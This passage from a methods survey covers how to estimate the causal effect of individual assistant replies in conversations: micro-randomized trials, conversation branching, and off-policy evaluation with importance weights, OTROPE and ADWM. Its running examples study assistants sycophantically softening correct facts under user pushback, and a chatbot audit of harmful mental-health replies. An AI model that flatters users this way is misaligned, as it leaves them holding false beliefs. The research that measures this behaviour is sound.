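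For the same reason, there is no unique way to divide a policy's gain among its replies. Moving from correct-then-soften to ask-then-hold adds 10 points. If the developer changes the opening first, asking subtracts 8 points and holding then adds 18. If the developer changes the response to pushback first, holding subtracts 4 points and asking then adds 14.

### Editing a finished conversation

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the user's messages fixed. It started from conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece to one of five models. The 627 tasks included writing code, querying a database and solving a maths problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.14 to 0.22 lower in these conversations than when they received the whole task in one message.

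The researchers tested whether the models' own earlier replies affected the result by replacing every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged". They left the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041), from 0.550 to 0.577.

This average is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. On tasks with a pass or fail result, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. It raised scores by 0.223 when the model had to write calls to software functions, but lowered them by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is worth keeping. The credit a reply gets always depends on what replaces it, which here was a reply with no content.

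Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time with "Acknowledged", had the model rewrite all its later replies to the recorded user messages, and scored the last one. In 151 of 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these replacements improved the final score.

The researchers chose only from conversations that had gone wrong, so that percentage does not describe conversations in general. On pass-or-fail tasks, they looked for cases where the model succeeded when given the whole task in one message but failed in the conversation. On the other tasks, the model's score had to be at least 0.10 lower in the conversation than with the single message. From 977 such cases, they took up to eight for each combination of model and task before they saw the result of any edit. Every selected conversation on a pass-or-fail task had already failed, so no edit could lower its score.

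The researchers also tried about six edits per conversation. Suppose having the model rewrite its replies led to a pass one time in ten, whatever the edit. Six attempts would produce at least one pass in 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶), even if no earlier reply had done any harm.

Replaying a conversation without the edit separates the effect of the edit from the effect of a second attempt. In 40 conversations, the researchers had Qwen3-14B continue from the same point twice, once with the edit and once without. The edited versions scored 0.085 higher on average (95% interval 0.027 to 0.154). Of 219 edits, 57 improved the score, 35 lowered it and 127 made no difference. Some earlier replies therefore hurt the score, at least with this model.

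Identifying these replies is much harder. The researchers took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it two more times. The edit had the same effect (helping, harming or changing nothing) in all three runs in only 43 conversations, even with sampling at its least random setting. A list of harmful replies based on one replay each would contain many mistakes.

Li and colleagues state that their effects leave out any later adaptation by the user. This is a modest loss when the user only supplies the facts of a coding problem, since the facts stay the same, but a serious one in a study of sycophancy. If a better second reply would have convinced the user, they would not have sent the angry third message in the recording.

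### Branching from the same point

A researcher with a simulated user can copy a conversation up to a chosen reply and continue it in two ways, with the user reacting to each. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in an audit of nine chatbots, reported in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. They ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with simulated users, each of whom had a vulnerability, such as depression or a tendency to psychosis, and an aim, such as getting approval for a risky plan. A judge model scored every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

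The researchers looked for the first reply in each conversation that scored at least 7 and was followed by another exchange. Another language model rewrote this reply to make it safer. The same chatbot and simulated user then wrote new messages to continue the conversation from both the original and the rewritten reply. The audit's methods give 518 qualifying conversations, but the caption to the results gives 482.

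One safer reply had a small but lasting effect. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the rewrite, and over the next five replies, the scores averaged about 0.4 points lower on a ten-point scale than in the original branch, with no clear sign that the difference was fading.

The researchers also had the chatbot answer two versions of the user message that came just before the concerning reply, the original and a calmer one. The calmer message had an effect of about 1.7 standard deviations on the chatbot's immediate answer, compared with about 0.4 for the effect of a rewritten chatbot reply on the next one. Both figures come from dividing the reported t-statistics by the square root of the number of conversations. These chatbots apparently responded more to what the user had just written than to the tone of their own previous reply.

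When a reply is chosen because it scored badly, the next one will often be better by chance, which could be mistaken for a real improvement. Weilnhammer and colleagues avoided this by generating new continuations after both the original and the rewritten reply. The comparison of the next reply may still be biased, because the judge could also see the earlier conversation, including the original or rewritten reply, and a milder transcript may have made it more lenient. This can't explain the five-turn result in the same way, because the judge scored each of those exchanges separately.

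The branches estimate the effect of repairing one reply without editing any later ones. A safety filter that also rewrote later replies would be a different policy and could have a larger effect. The simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe replies, so the results also depend on how they reacted to a safer one.

An average over hundreds of conversations doesn't show whether a particular reply mattered in one of them. With only one continuation per branch, a difference in outcome between branches may be due to chance. If about half of all continuations succeed, a researcher would need 50 from each branch to reduce the standard error of the difference to 10 percentage points (√(0.5/50) = 0.10). That is feasible with a simulated user, but a person can continue a conversation from a given point only once.

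### Randomizing the same person many times

With people, a researcher can randomize the action and compare averages. A micro-randomized trial does this repeatedly for each participant, often at hundreds of decision points. A common example is HeartSteps, a trial of an app that encourages inactive adults to exercise. It followed 37 people for six weeks (Qian 2025, *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*). Five times a day, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion to take a short walk or stretch, with a 60% chance of sending one. It sent nothing if the person was driving or already walking.

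The usual outcome in such trials is proximal, meaning that researchers measure it soon after the action. In HeartSteps, it was the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. Boruvka, Almirall and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing Time-Varying Causal Effect Moderation in Mobile Health*, define the effect of the action at decision point t as

E[Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 1) − Yₜ₊₁(Āₜ₋₁, 0) | Sₜ].

Here Yₜ₊₁ is the outcome that follows, and 1 and 0 stand for the two actions. Āₜ₋₁ is the sequence of actions the trial had already assigned, and Sₜ is the part of the history the researcher wants to examine. If Sₜ is empty, the result is an average over all histories. Statisticians call this quantity the causal excursion effect because it compares two brief departures, or excursions, from the trial's policy.

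Since the researcher knows the probability p of action 1 after each history, the effect equals

E[A × Y / p − (1 − A) × Y / (1 − p) | Sₜ],

where A is 1 or 0 depending on the action taken. This is inverse probability weighting applied to one decision at a time.

Suppose an assistant talks with the same users for weeks about many false beliefs. Each time someone pushes back, software randomly selects whether the assistant holds or softens. It chooses holding 80% of the time for users who name a source, and 20% of the time for the rest. The outcome is whether the user's next message states the correct fact. These are invented results for 1,000 moments of pushback:

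| User | Assistant held | Of these, correct | Assistant softened | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a source | 400 | 240 | 100 | 40 |
| Names no source | 100 | 30 | 400 | 40 |

A plain comparison gives 54% after holding and 16% after softening. The weighted averages are

- holding: (240/0.8 + 30/0.2) / 1,000 = 0.45
- softening: (40/0.2 + 40/0.8) / 1,000 = 0.25

The effect is therefore 20 points, not 38, which matches the difference within each group.

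Boruvka and colleagues estimate the effect with a weighted regression that subtracts a probability of treatment from the action. As in A-learning, this makes errors in the rest of the model cancel on average. The estimate therefore stays sound in large samples even if the researcher models the outcome badly. This is a considerable advantage when the history is a transcript, which nobody could model completely.

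A researcher can also ask when an action works. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2020) describes how to test whether a suggestion in HeartSteps becomes less effective as the days pass, or has a different effect if the user received a planning prompt the evening before. For an assistant, the equivalent test would be whether holding its position helps less if it already did so one turn earlier.

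### The trial's own odds

Excursion effects depend on how likely the trial was to assign each action at other decision points, so Boruvka and colleagues advise researchers to report those probabilities along with the effect. The dependence is clearest when the outcome comes several decisions later, because the effect then averages over the actions that the trial assigned in between.

In the Great Wall trial, where a fair coin is tossed after pushback, the credit for asking is +3 points. A trial with different odds would produce a different figure, and that figure would be an equally correct excursion effect.

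Some researchers define the later actions differently. Lin and Qian (2025), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments*, extend the method to decisions with more than two options, such as a message about walking, a message about stretching and no message. When their outcome covers several decision points, they compare an option with the reference action, assuming that the reference action is taken at every later point. If softening were the reference action in the Great Wall trial, asking would get a credit of −8 points under this convention. Two teams could therefore analyse the same conversations with sound methods and disagree about whether the question helped.

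### Effects on the final outcome

A proximal outcome can also give the wrong impression, as users' immediate engagement does in the Great Wall trial. Qian therefore defines an effect on the final, or distal, outcome:

τ(t) = E[Y(trial's policy, but with action 1 at t) − Y(trial's policy, but with action 0 at t)].

Everyone follows the trial's policy before and after decision point t, and Y is the final result. The effect of the action at t on Y includes whatever that action changes later in the conversation, such as the user's messages and the chance that another decision point occurs.

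One of Qian's examples concerns the burden of repeated messages. Suppose each reply that contains evidence adds β points to a user's quiz score, but every pair of consecutive replies with evidence tires the user and costs α points. If the trial includes evidence with probability p each time, the effect of including it in one reply in the middle of the conversation is

τ = β − 2αp,

because the reply forms a pair with the one before it and the one after it whenever those also contain evidence. With β = 1 and α = 0.8, the effect is +0.6 if p is 0.25, +0.2 if p is 0.5 and −0.2 if p is 0.75. The users are the same in all three trials, yet evidence appears helpful in two of them and harmful in the third.

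An action can also reduce later opportunities. For example, if a blunt reply makes some users leave, they miss any useful explanation that would have followed. The effect on the final outcome includes this loss, but the usual proximal effect does not because it covers only moments when the person was available.

HeartSteps aimed to build a lasting habit, so Qian used average daily steps in the sixth week as the final outcome. The estimated effect of one suggestion during the first five weeks was 69 steps a day (95% interval −107 to 245). A model that let the effect change steadily over time gave 344 steps for the first suggestion (−74 to 761) and about 3.4 fewer for each later decision point (−7.5 to 0.7). Qian suggests that early prompts may matter most because they help people start a habit. That is plausible, but all three intervals include zero.

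Such wide intervals are to be expected. About 80% of the decision points in HeartSteps were suitable for randomization, which gives roughly 6,200 randomized moments, each with a step count for the next half hour, but only 37 final results. Researchers can learn a lot about immediate reactions from extra decision points, but much less about lasting benefit, for which they need more people.

### Credit under a chosen policy

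A developer usually wants to know how a reply performs under the policy they plan to release, although averaging over the trial's randomization probabilities is convenient. A hybrid trial can measure this by using a SMART for the few large decisions and micro-randomization for the many small ones.

Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey (2026), in *Evaluating Time-Varying Treatment Effects in Hybrid SMART-MRT Designs*, describe M-Bridge, a trial to reduce heavy drinking among 591 first-year college students. Researchers randomly assigned the students to receive an online programme either before the autumn term or during its first month. The students then reported their drinking every two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the 158 who reported heavy drinking to receive either an email listing sources of help or an invitation to chat with an online health coach. They also randomly varied the prompts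 to fill in each report, with some stressing the benefit to the student and others the benefit to other people.

The trial can compare the two prompts averaged over all versions of the programme, or under one fixed policy, such as starting early and sending the email to heavy drinkers. These comparisons can differ, just as the credit for asking is +3 points if a fair coin toss decides whether the assistant holds or softens, +14 if it always holds and −8 if it always softens.

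Estimating the effect under a fixed policy differs from estimating it only among people who received a certain treatment. The researchers assigned only heavy drinkers to the coach, but a policy that offers the coach to heavy drinkers also covers the students who never need one. Li, Nahum-Shani and Dempsey therefore weight the data to represent everyone who would follow the policy.

A trial could use a SMART to randomize how the assistant opens and how it responds to pushback, and micro-randomize a smaller feature of each reply, such as whether it ends with a question. The researcher could then estimate the effect of ending with a question when the assistant follows ask-then-hold.

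### Feedback for student therapists

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026) applied micro-randomization to a tool based on language models. For five weeks, 25 doctoral students in a psychotherapy course practised by speaking with simulated patients. After each session, software randomly assigned one of four review activities with equal probability. The activities differed in whether the student received AI feedback and in whether they reflected on the session as a whole or on particular things they had said. Students practised when they liked, so each was randomized between 1 and 14 times, with a median of 7.

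After the review, students rated how valuable the practice had been and whether they had gained useful insights, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.61 for the reference activity, which had no feedback and a reflection on the whole session. The other activities had these effects:

| Review activity | Difference in rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback, reflection on particular statements | −0.55 | −2.18 to 1.08 |
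| AI feedback, reflection on the whole session | +0.05 | −0.91 to 1.02 |
| AI feedback, reflection on particular statements | +1.29 | 0.29 to 2.29 |

AI feedback therefore added almost nothing when students reflected on the whole session, but about 1.8 points when they reflected on particular statements. When AI feedback was combined with reflection on particular statements, students compared their own words with an alternative from the AI and then wrote a new version. They also wrote more than with the reference activity.

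A software fault weakens the evidence. In 48% of the cases in which students should have reflected on the whole session, the questions did not always appear. This affected the reference activity, which Louie and colleagues compared with all the others. Their main analysis left these cases out. Including them reduced the estimate for the best activity to 1.00 (0.32 to 1.67) but did not change the conclusion. Missing answers may be a bigger problem, because students gave ratings after only 91 of 171 sessions. If some activities made satisfied students more likely to answer, the comparison would be biased despite the randomization.

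The students' skills did not clearly improve. In the session after the best-rated activity, they asked fewer good questions, according to an automatic classifier (effect −0.129, interval −0.25 to −0.01). Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying out other techniques. The drop could also be due to chance, since the researchers compared three activities with the reference on four skills. Twelve independent tests with no real effects would have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. Either way, the rating right after an activity was a poor guide to performance in the next session.

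This trial randomized what happened after a conversation, not a reply within it. Giving credit to a single reply would require the software to intervene during the conversation.

### Randomizing a reply within a conversation

Fresh and Shin propose such a design. The researcher observes the history H up to a certain turn and then randomly chooses between two messages, a and a′. An indicator Q is 1 if the conversation is eligible for randomization at that turn and 0 if it is not. The design identifies

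E[Y(H, a) − Y(H, a′) | Q = 1],

the average effect of sending one message instead of the other in eligible conversations.

The restriction matters because the trial contains no comparison anywhere else. For example, the second coin toss in the Great Wall trial can't show what softening would have done to the users who engaged, because the assistant never softened with them. Researchers may also exclude some histories on purpose, such as when a user is in distress and one of the messages could do harm.

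The design randomizes within the conversation, as a SMART does, but Fresh and Shin use it to estimate the effect of a message at a given point, not to find the best policy.

Full histories almost never repeat, so Fresh and Shin suggest grouping them by features such as topic or civility, estimating the effect in each group and then averaging. This average depends on how common each kind of history is. Of the 400 users who pushed back in the Great Wall trial, 240 had been asked a question and 160 had been corrected. Holding was 30 points better than softening in the first group and 10 points worse in the second, so its average advantage was 14 points. If the assistant had asked only a quarter of all users a question, more of the pushback would have followed a correction, and the average advantage would have been about 3 points.

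If holding works better with users who name a source, getting other users to name one might not make holding work better with them. Users who name a source may differ in other ways, and the trial randomized the assistant's reply, not what the user had said before it.

### Why a randomized message does not isolate its tone

Researchers are often more interested in one feature of a message, such as warmth, than in the message itself. Randomizing the message does not isolate the effect of that feature, because other features can vary with it. For example, Fresh and Shin point out that a civil message may also differ from an uncivil one in emotional intensity or in how expert the speaker seems.

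Suppose 60% of users are correct on the quiz after a warm reply of 120 words and 50% after a blunt reply of 60 words. The replies differ by 10 points in their effect, and a larger trial would only measure this difference more precisely. To separate warmth from length, the researcher could cross the two features:

| | 60 words | 120 words |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 50% | 58% |
| Warm | 52% | 60% |

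In this invented example, length accounts for 8 of the 10 points and warmth for 2. But the table separates only the features that the researcher thought to cross. For example, the warm replies might also sound less certain, and users might be reacting to that.

Using many wordings of each kind helps in a more limited way. If a study compares only one warm reply with one blunt reply, a single odd phrase could explain the result. Such oddities tend to average out across fifty replies of each kind, but a feature that regularly accompanies warmth does not, because most of the warm replies contain it.

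The effect of warmth is identified only if warmth is the only feature of the message that affects the outcome, or if the other features that affect the outcome are unrelated to warmth. Fresh and Shin consider both conditions very demanding. They also examine a method that treats random assignment as an instrument, something that affects the outcome only by changing the feature of interest. An instruction to be warm would fail this test if it also made replies longer and the length affected what users learned.

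The researcher could instead limit the assistant to a fixed set of approved messages. The same messages and similar histories would then recur often enough to compare, and reviewers could match the messages in length and content beforehand. Fresh and Shin see this as making the problem more tractable but less realistic. Since the same words can have a different tone in a different context, reviewers should also rate each message alongside the conversation that preceded it.

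## Can conversation logs replace a new trial?

A company whose assistant is already in use has records of many conversations. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how users would fare under a policy other than the logging policy, which is the one that produced the records. This appeals to developers because they could compare many candidate policies with one set of logs, without trying any of them on people.

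Suppose an assistant has had 1,000 conversations about the Great Wall with users like those in the trial. It opened with a question 10% of the time and with a correction otherwise. When users pushed back, it held its position 20% of the time and softened otherwise. Software made both choices at random and recorded the probabilities. Every user later took the quiz, and about 55% answered correctly. The developer wants to know whether ask-then-hold, whose true value is 0.66, would do better.

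### Reweighting whole conversations

The probability of a particular conversation is a product of terms for the user and terms for the assistant. With μ for the logging policy, it is

P(first message) × μ(a₁ | h₁) × P(reaction | h₁, a₁) × μ(a₂ | h₂) × …

Under a new policy π, the user's terms stay the same and π replaces μ. Dividing the new probability by the old one cancels everything about the user and leaves

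W = [π(a₁ | h₁) / μ(a₁ | h₁)] × [π(a₂ | h₂) / μ(a₂ | h₂)] × …

Each factor in W is an importance ratio, written ρ. Multiplying a conversation's probability under μ by W gives its probability under π, so the average of W × Y over the logs is an unbiased estimate of the value of π. This method, called trajectory importance sampling, needs no model of how people behave, but it assumes overlap, correct probabilities and future users who resemble the recorded ones.

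For a policy that leaves nothing to chance, W is the same weight as in a SMART. The assistant asked a question in about 100 conversations. About 40 of these users engaged, and each of their conversations gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10. Of the 60 who pushed back, about 12 met an assistant that held its position, and their weight is 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50. The other 948 conversations get a weight of zero. If 75% of the first group and 60% of the second answer correctly, the estimate is

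(10 × 30 + 50 × 7.2) / 1,000 = 0.66.

The answer is right on average, but it rests on very few people. If one of the 12 users had given a different answer on the quiz, the estimate would have moved by 5 percentage points. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted conversations that would carry as much information:

(ΣW)² / ΣW² = 1,000² / (40 × 10² + 12 × 50²) = 1,000,000 / 34,000 ≈ 29.

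In the SMART with 800 users, the same formula gives 250 for ask-then-hold. The standard error from the logs is 0.090, three times the trial's, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.84. That interval includes 0.55, so the logs can't show that the new policy beats the current one. The developer would need about 8,700 logged conversations to match the trial's precision.

### Two ways to tame the weights

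As in the trial, the estimate divides by the sum of the weights, a method known as self-normalized or weighted importance sampling, and its standard error is 0.090. Dividing by 1,000 instead would raise the standard error to 0.143 and could produce an estimated success rate above 100%. Self-normalization has a small bias that disappears as the logs grow. It fails when one weight is much larger than the others, because the estimate then roughly equals the outcome of that one conversation.

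The other improvement helps when results arrive during the conversation. Suppose the developer also wants to know what share of users would push back under ask-then-hold. Weighting whole conversations uses only the 12 users who pushed back and with whom the assistant then held its position, and gives 12 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.6, with a standard error of 0.17. But a user's pushback can't depend on what the assistant does afterwards, so the weight for the second action only adds noise. Weighting by the opening alone uses all 60 users who pushed back and gives 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.6, with a standard error of 0.075.

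In general, if Rₜ is the result after turn t, this per-decision estimator averages

Σₜ (ρ₁ × … × ρₜ) × Rₜ.

In *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000) connected methods of this kind in reinforcement learning with importance sampling, an older statistical technique. In *Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Csáji (2006) credits them with the per-decision version and notes that it is unbiased. The per-decision version has no advantage over ordinary importance sampling when the only outcome is a quiz taken after the conversation, because every action comes before the quiz.

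### Filling the gaps with a model

A researcher can also avoid weights by fitting a model to the logs and calculating the policy's value from its predictions. If the model is a table of averages, this is the g-formula, and the estimate still depends on the same 12 users. A more precise estimate requires a model that also uses information from other conversations.

Suppose the researcher fits a regression in which holding has the same effect after either opening. Most of the pushback in the logs followed a correction, where holding does slightly worse than softening, so the regression underestimates how well holding works after a question. It predicts that about 33% of users who were asked a question would be correct if the assistant held its position, when the true figure is 60%. The estimated value of ask-then-hold drops to 0.50, below that of the assistant's current behaviour, and the smaller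 standard error makes this wrong estimate look more reliable.

A doubly robust estimator uses the weights to correct the model's errors, as Murphy's estimator does in trials. For two decisions, it averages

V̂₁ + ρ₁ (V̂₂ − Q̂₁) + ρ₁ρ₂ (Y − Q̂₂).

Q̂ is the predicted outcome after the action the assistant took, and V̂ is the prediction averaged over the actions that π would take. In *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Li (2015) extended the estimator from single decisions to sequences. As in trials, poor predictions do not bias the estimator when the odds are known. If the researcher has to estimate the odds, either the odds or the predictions must be right to avoid bias.

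The 1,000 logs would give these results on average:

| Estimator | Estimate for ask-then-hold | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory weights, fixed divisor | 0.66 | 0.143 |
| Self-normalized weights | 0.66 | 0.090 |
| Regression that ignores the opening's influence on holding | 0.50 | 0.057 |
| Doubly robust, with that regression | 0.66 | 0.100 |
| Doubly robust, with accurate predictions | 0.66 | 0.089 |

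The figures for the doubly robust estimates treat the predictions as fixed. Even accurate predictions barely improve on self-normalized weights here, because a user's pushback only weakly predicts whether that user will pass the quiz. Better predictors, such as an earlier quiz score, would help more.

Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, added self-normalized weights to the doubly robust estimator. They also proposed MAGIC, which uses weights for the first few decisions and a model's predictions for the rest. It combines estimates from different switch points to minimize the estimated mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias. MAGIC did best overall in their simulations, but it must estimate the model's bias from the same logs, which is hardest when few conversations match the new policy.

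### How weights grow with length

Suppose an assistant chooses between two actions at each of ten turns by tossing a fair coin. A deterministic policy matches, on average, one conversation in 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and each matching conversation gets a weight of 1,024. A developer with 1,000 logs has a 38% chance of finding no match. In that case, dividing the weighted sum of outcomes by a fixed number gives an estimate of zero, and self-normalization, which divides by the sum of the weights, gives no estimate because that sum is zero.

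Policies that keep some randomness are easier to evaluate. If the new policy takes its preferred action with probability q at every turn, 1,000 logs from the coin-tossing assistant have roughly these effective sample sizes:

| q | 5 turns | 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 822 | 676 |
| 75% | 328 | 107 |
| 90% | 84 | 7 |
| 100% | 31 | 1 |

Logs can therefore support small adjustments to an assistant long after they have become useless for a complete change of policy.

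The problem is far worse if the action is the exact text of a reply. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a new model gives each token 1.05 times the probability the old model did, a 200-token reply gets a weight of 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If the ratio is 0.95, the weight is about 1/28,500. One reply of the first kind can therefore count as much as hundreds of millions of the second, even though the two models differ only slightly at each token.

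The same growth appears in real agents, systems in which a language model takes actions such as clicking on web pages. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of policies on four benchmarks and reports weights that span roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. One doubly robust estimate reached about 6 × 10²⁰ on a task scored from 0 to 1.

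A developer can avoid much of this by weighting labels such as "hold" and "soften" instead of exact words. The full ratio for a reply is the ratio for its label multiplied by the ratio for its wording, given the label. Dropping the wording ratio is safe if both policies word each type of reply in the same way, or if the differences in wording don't affect users.

### Recording a little randomness

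If an assistant always softens after pushback, its logs lack overlap with ask-then-hold, however many conversations they contain. A language model that always chooses the most probable token has this problem with every reply, because it effectively has only one possible reply to each conversation history. Its replies vary between users only because their histories differ.

Comparing logs from before and after an update doesn't fully solve the problem. Even if the old version softened its answers and the new one didn't, their users may also have differed, perhaps because a news story about the Great Wall appeared between the two periods.

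Deliberate randomization restores overlap. When a user pushes back, software can choose between holding and softening with set probabilities and record those probabilities with the action. The developer can then weight the conversations correctly even if the probabilities varied between users. The probabilities also affect how much information the logs provide. In the example, raising the chance of holding from 20% to 50% would increase the effective sample size for ask-then-hold from 29 to about 62. Also raising the chance of a question from 10% to 30% would increase it to about 188. Collecting such logs amounts to running a trial with unequal probabilities, and it raises the same ethical question of which replies it is acceptable to give people at random.

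The developer also has to record what the assistant did, which may differ from what the model wrote. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model playing a household game wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not a permitted command at that point. Software replaced it with the closest permitted command, which sent the agent to a cabinet. The next observation came from the cabinet command, so a log of only the model's words would attach the result to the wrong action.

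### A health coach with seven users

*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) applied these methods to conversations with people. Seven students uploaded data from Apple's Health app and discussed it with a coach built on a language model. They typically talked for more than an hour, spread over several days, and could rate each reply from one to five stars. The study covered 23 sessions and 350 turns, 280 of them rated.

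The researchers treated each reply as two decisions: which tool to use, if any, and whether to be concise or detailed. The coach could search the web, run code to analyse the student's data, or send emails such as reminders. They evaluated four policies: never using a tool, always using one, following simple rules for when to use one, and following the same rules adjusted for the user's health literacy.

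Nobody had recorded the probabilities of the coach's choices, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them by training classifiers to predict each choice from the conversation and the user's characteristics. They capped the resulting weights at 50. They used self-normalized weights for an objective score, which combined tool success with measures such as speed and clarity. For ratings, they used a doubly robust estimator that also corrected for missing ratings.

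| Policy | Objective score | Satisfaction | Weighted total (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted for literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the highest total, although it scores lower than never using one on both the objective score and satisfaction. Tool success has a weight of 0.5 in the total for users with high health literacy and 0.2 for the others, but these weights are not used in the separate columns for the objective score and satisfaction. The researchers fixed the weights in advance, but another reasonable choice could have put a different policy first.

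They also estimated, in four subgroups, the effect of always using a tool compared with never using one. Self-efficacy here means people's confidence that they can deal with difficulties.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Objective score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

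Ozolcer and Bae conclude that a policy with a good average can harm some users. That is surely possible, but the study split seven people into four subgroups, so at least one subgroup had only one student. The subgroup results also fit poorly with the overall result, since tools improved the objective score in three of the four subgroups but lowered it overall. An ordinary average of the subgroups could be that low only if more than half of the turns came from users with low literacy and high self-efficacy. Self-normalization may explain part of the mismatch, because the weights give each subgroup a different share of the overall score under each policy.

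The reconstructed probabilities are another weak point. The classifier's predictions for tool use were off by about 16 percentage points on average, which Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge can bias the estimates. Hardly any weights reached the cap of 50, which they take as a good sign, but a classifier can produce moderate weights even when the coach had almost no chance of acting differently. The confidence intervals come from resampling sessions, so they don't fully reflect how much the results would change with seven other students.

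The estimates also leave out delayed effects. Ozolcer and Bae treated each turn as a separate decision, given the conversation so far, and say they "do not claim unbiased long-horizon policy value". Their method estimates how well a policy would do if it chose one reply in a history that the original coach had produced. An evaluator who scores one reply to a fixed history measures the same hybrid. Their method would miss the benefit if a tool call on turn 3 produced a chart that helped the student on turn 8, and the harm if slow tool calls wore the student out.

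The study shows that a small team can run the whole procedure on real conversations. Ozolcer and Bae consider the procedure stable enough to guide improvements without new user trials, but the data support a more modest use, such as choosing which policies to include in a trial.

### Borrowing from similar replies

*OTROPE* avoids likelihood ratios altogether. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, consider a developer who has human ratings of an old model's replies but none of a new model's. The developer can generate replies from the new model and have a language model judge them, but the judge makes mistakes. The method estimates those mistakes from the rated replies and subtracts them:

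estimate = average judge score for the new replies + Σ wᵢ × (human rating − judge score) for the old replies.

The weights wᵢ come from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another over the least total distance. A program turns every prompt and reply into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then weights the old replies to minimize the total distance needed to move them onto the new ones. In its simplest form, the method assigns each new reply the judge's error on the nearest old reply. The version in the experiments combines the errors on several nearby old replies.

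This requires old and new replies to overlap in meaning rather than in exact wording, which is much easier to achieve. But every kind of reply the new model gives must have close neighbours among the old replies, and the judge must make similar errors on neighbouring replies. If the judge is accurate everywhere, the weights hardly matter, so the method has a form of double robustness.

Xiang and colleagues compared estimation methods on two public collections of human preferences, where a model's value was the share of comparisons it won against other models. For GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of replies, the average error was 4.9 percentage points with a weighted combination of small judge models, 8.8 with the doubly robust estimator, and 8.6 with a method that corrected the judges without reweighting. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the errors were 1.0, 6.5 and 7.5 points,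 respectively.

The gains were less clear for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RewardBench 2, the other collection. Optimal transport had an error of 10.3 points, compared with 12.5 for the doubly robust estimator, but its error had a standard deviation of 7.7 points over ten repetitions. The competing estimators also had to use ratios from a classifier because the models' own probabilities were not available. The tests therefore don't show that optimal transport would beat weighting with recorded probabilities.

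Their theory explains a less obvious way that doubly robust estimators fail. When overlap is poor, nearly all the weights in a sample may be close to zero, so the correction almost vanishes and the judge's bias remains. The estimate can look stable from sample to sample until a rare, enormous weight appears.

Optimal transport can be unreliable for negations because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a sentence and its negation may have similar embeddings. A judge that overrates sycophantic replies might make a large error on "The Wall is visible from the Moon" and none on "The Wall is not visible from the Moon", which would violate the assumption that replies with similar embeddings have similar errors. Researchers studying honesty would need to check that their embeddings separate such pairs.

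OTROPE covers only single replies, and Xiang and colleagues leave conversations for later work. Extending the method is not straightforward because a developer can generate the new model's reply to a recorded message, but not the real user's response to that reply.

### Simulating what happens next

Liu and colleagues propose generating the missing responses. Their system, ADWM, learns a world model, which predicts what an agent will observe after each action. ADWM compresses each observation into 64 numbers and trains a diffusion model on logged episodes. A diffusion model generates a plausible observation by starting with random noise and removing it step by step.

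To evaluate a new agent, ADWM gives it a logged starting point. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next observation, and these steps repeat until the simulated episode ends. An adapter translates the 64 numbers into a form the agent can read. A separate component predicts the reward, and the average over 32 or more simulated episodes is the estimated value.

The researchers tested ADWM on question answering, simulated science experiments, household tasks and shopping on a mock website. No people took part. For each task, they trained the world model on between 256 and 744 episodes from other agents. They then made five versions of each agent they wanted to evaluate, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions replaced by random ones, and used ADWM to rank the versions.

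The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The next-best method, self-normalized weighting, reached 0.48. But it is easier to tell a working agent from one that acts at random than to tell two good agents apart. The averages over five runs also hid a lot of variation between runs. For one household agent, the correlation ranged from −0.50 to 1.00.

The estimated values were also far too high, between 0.36 and 0.79 for agents whose true scores never exceeded 0.25. One household agent's true success rate fell from 25% to zero as its actions became random, but the estimate fell only from 79% to 78%. The overestimates may be partly due to the training procedure, which showed the model successful episodes five times as often as they occurred. A developer could perhaps use ADWM to choose agents for further testing, but not to predict how often an agent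 will succeed.

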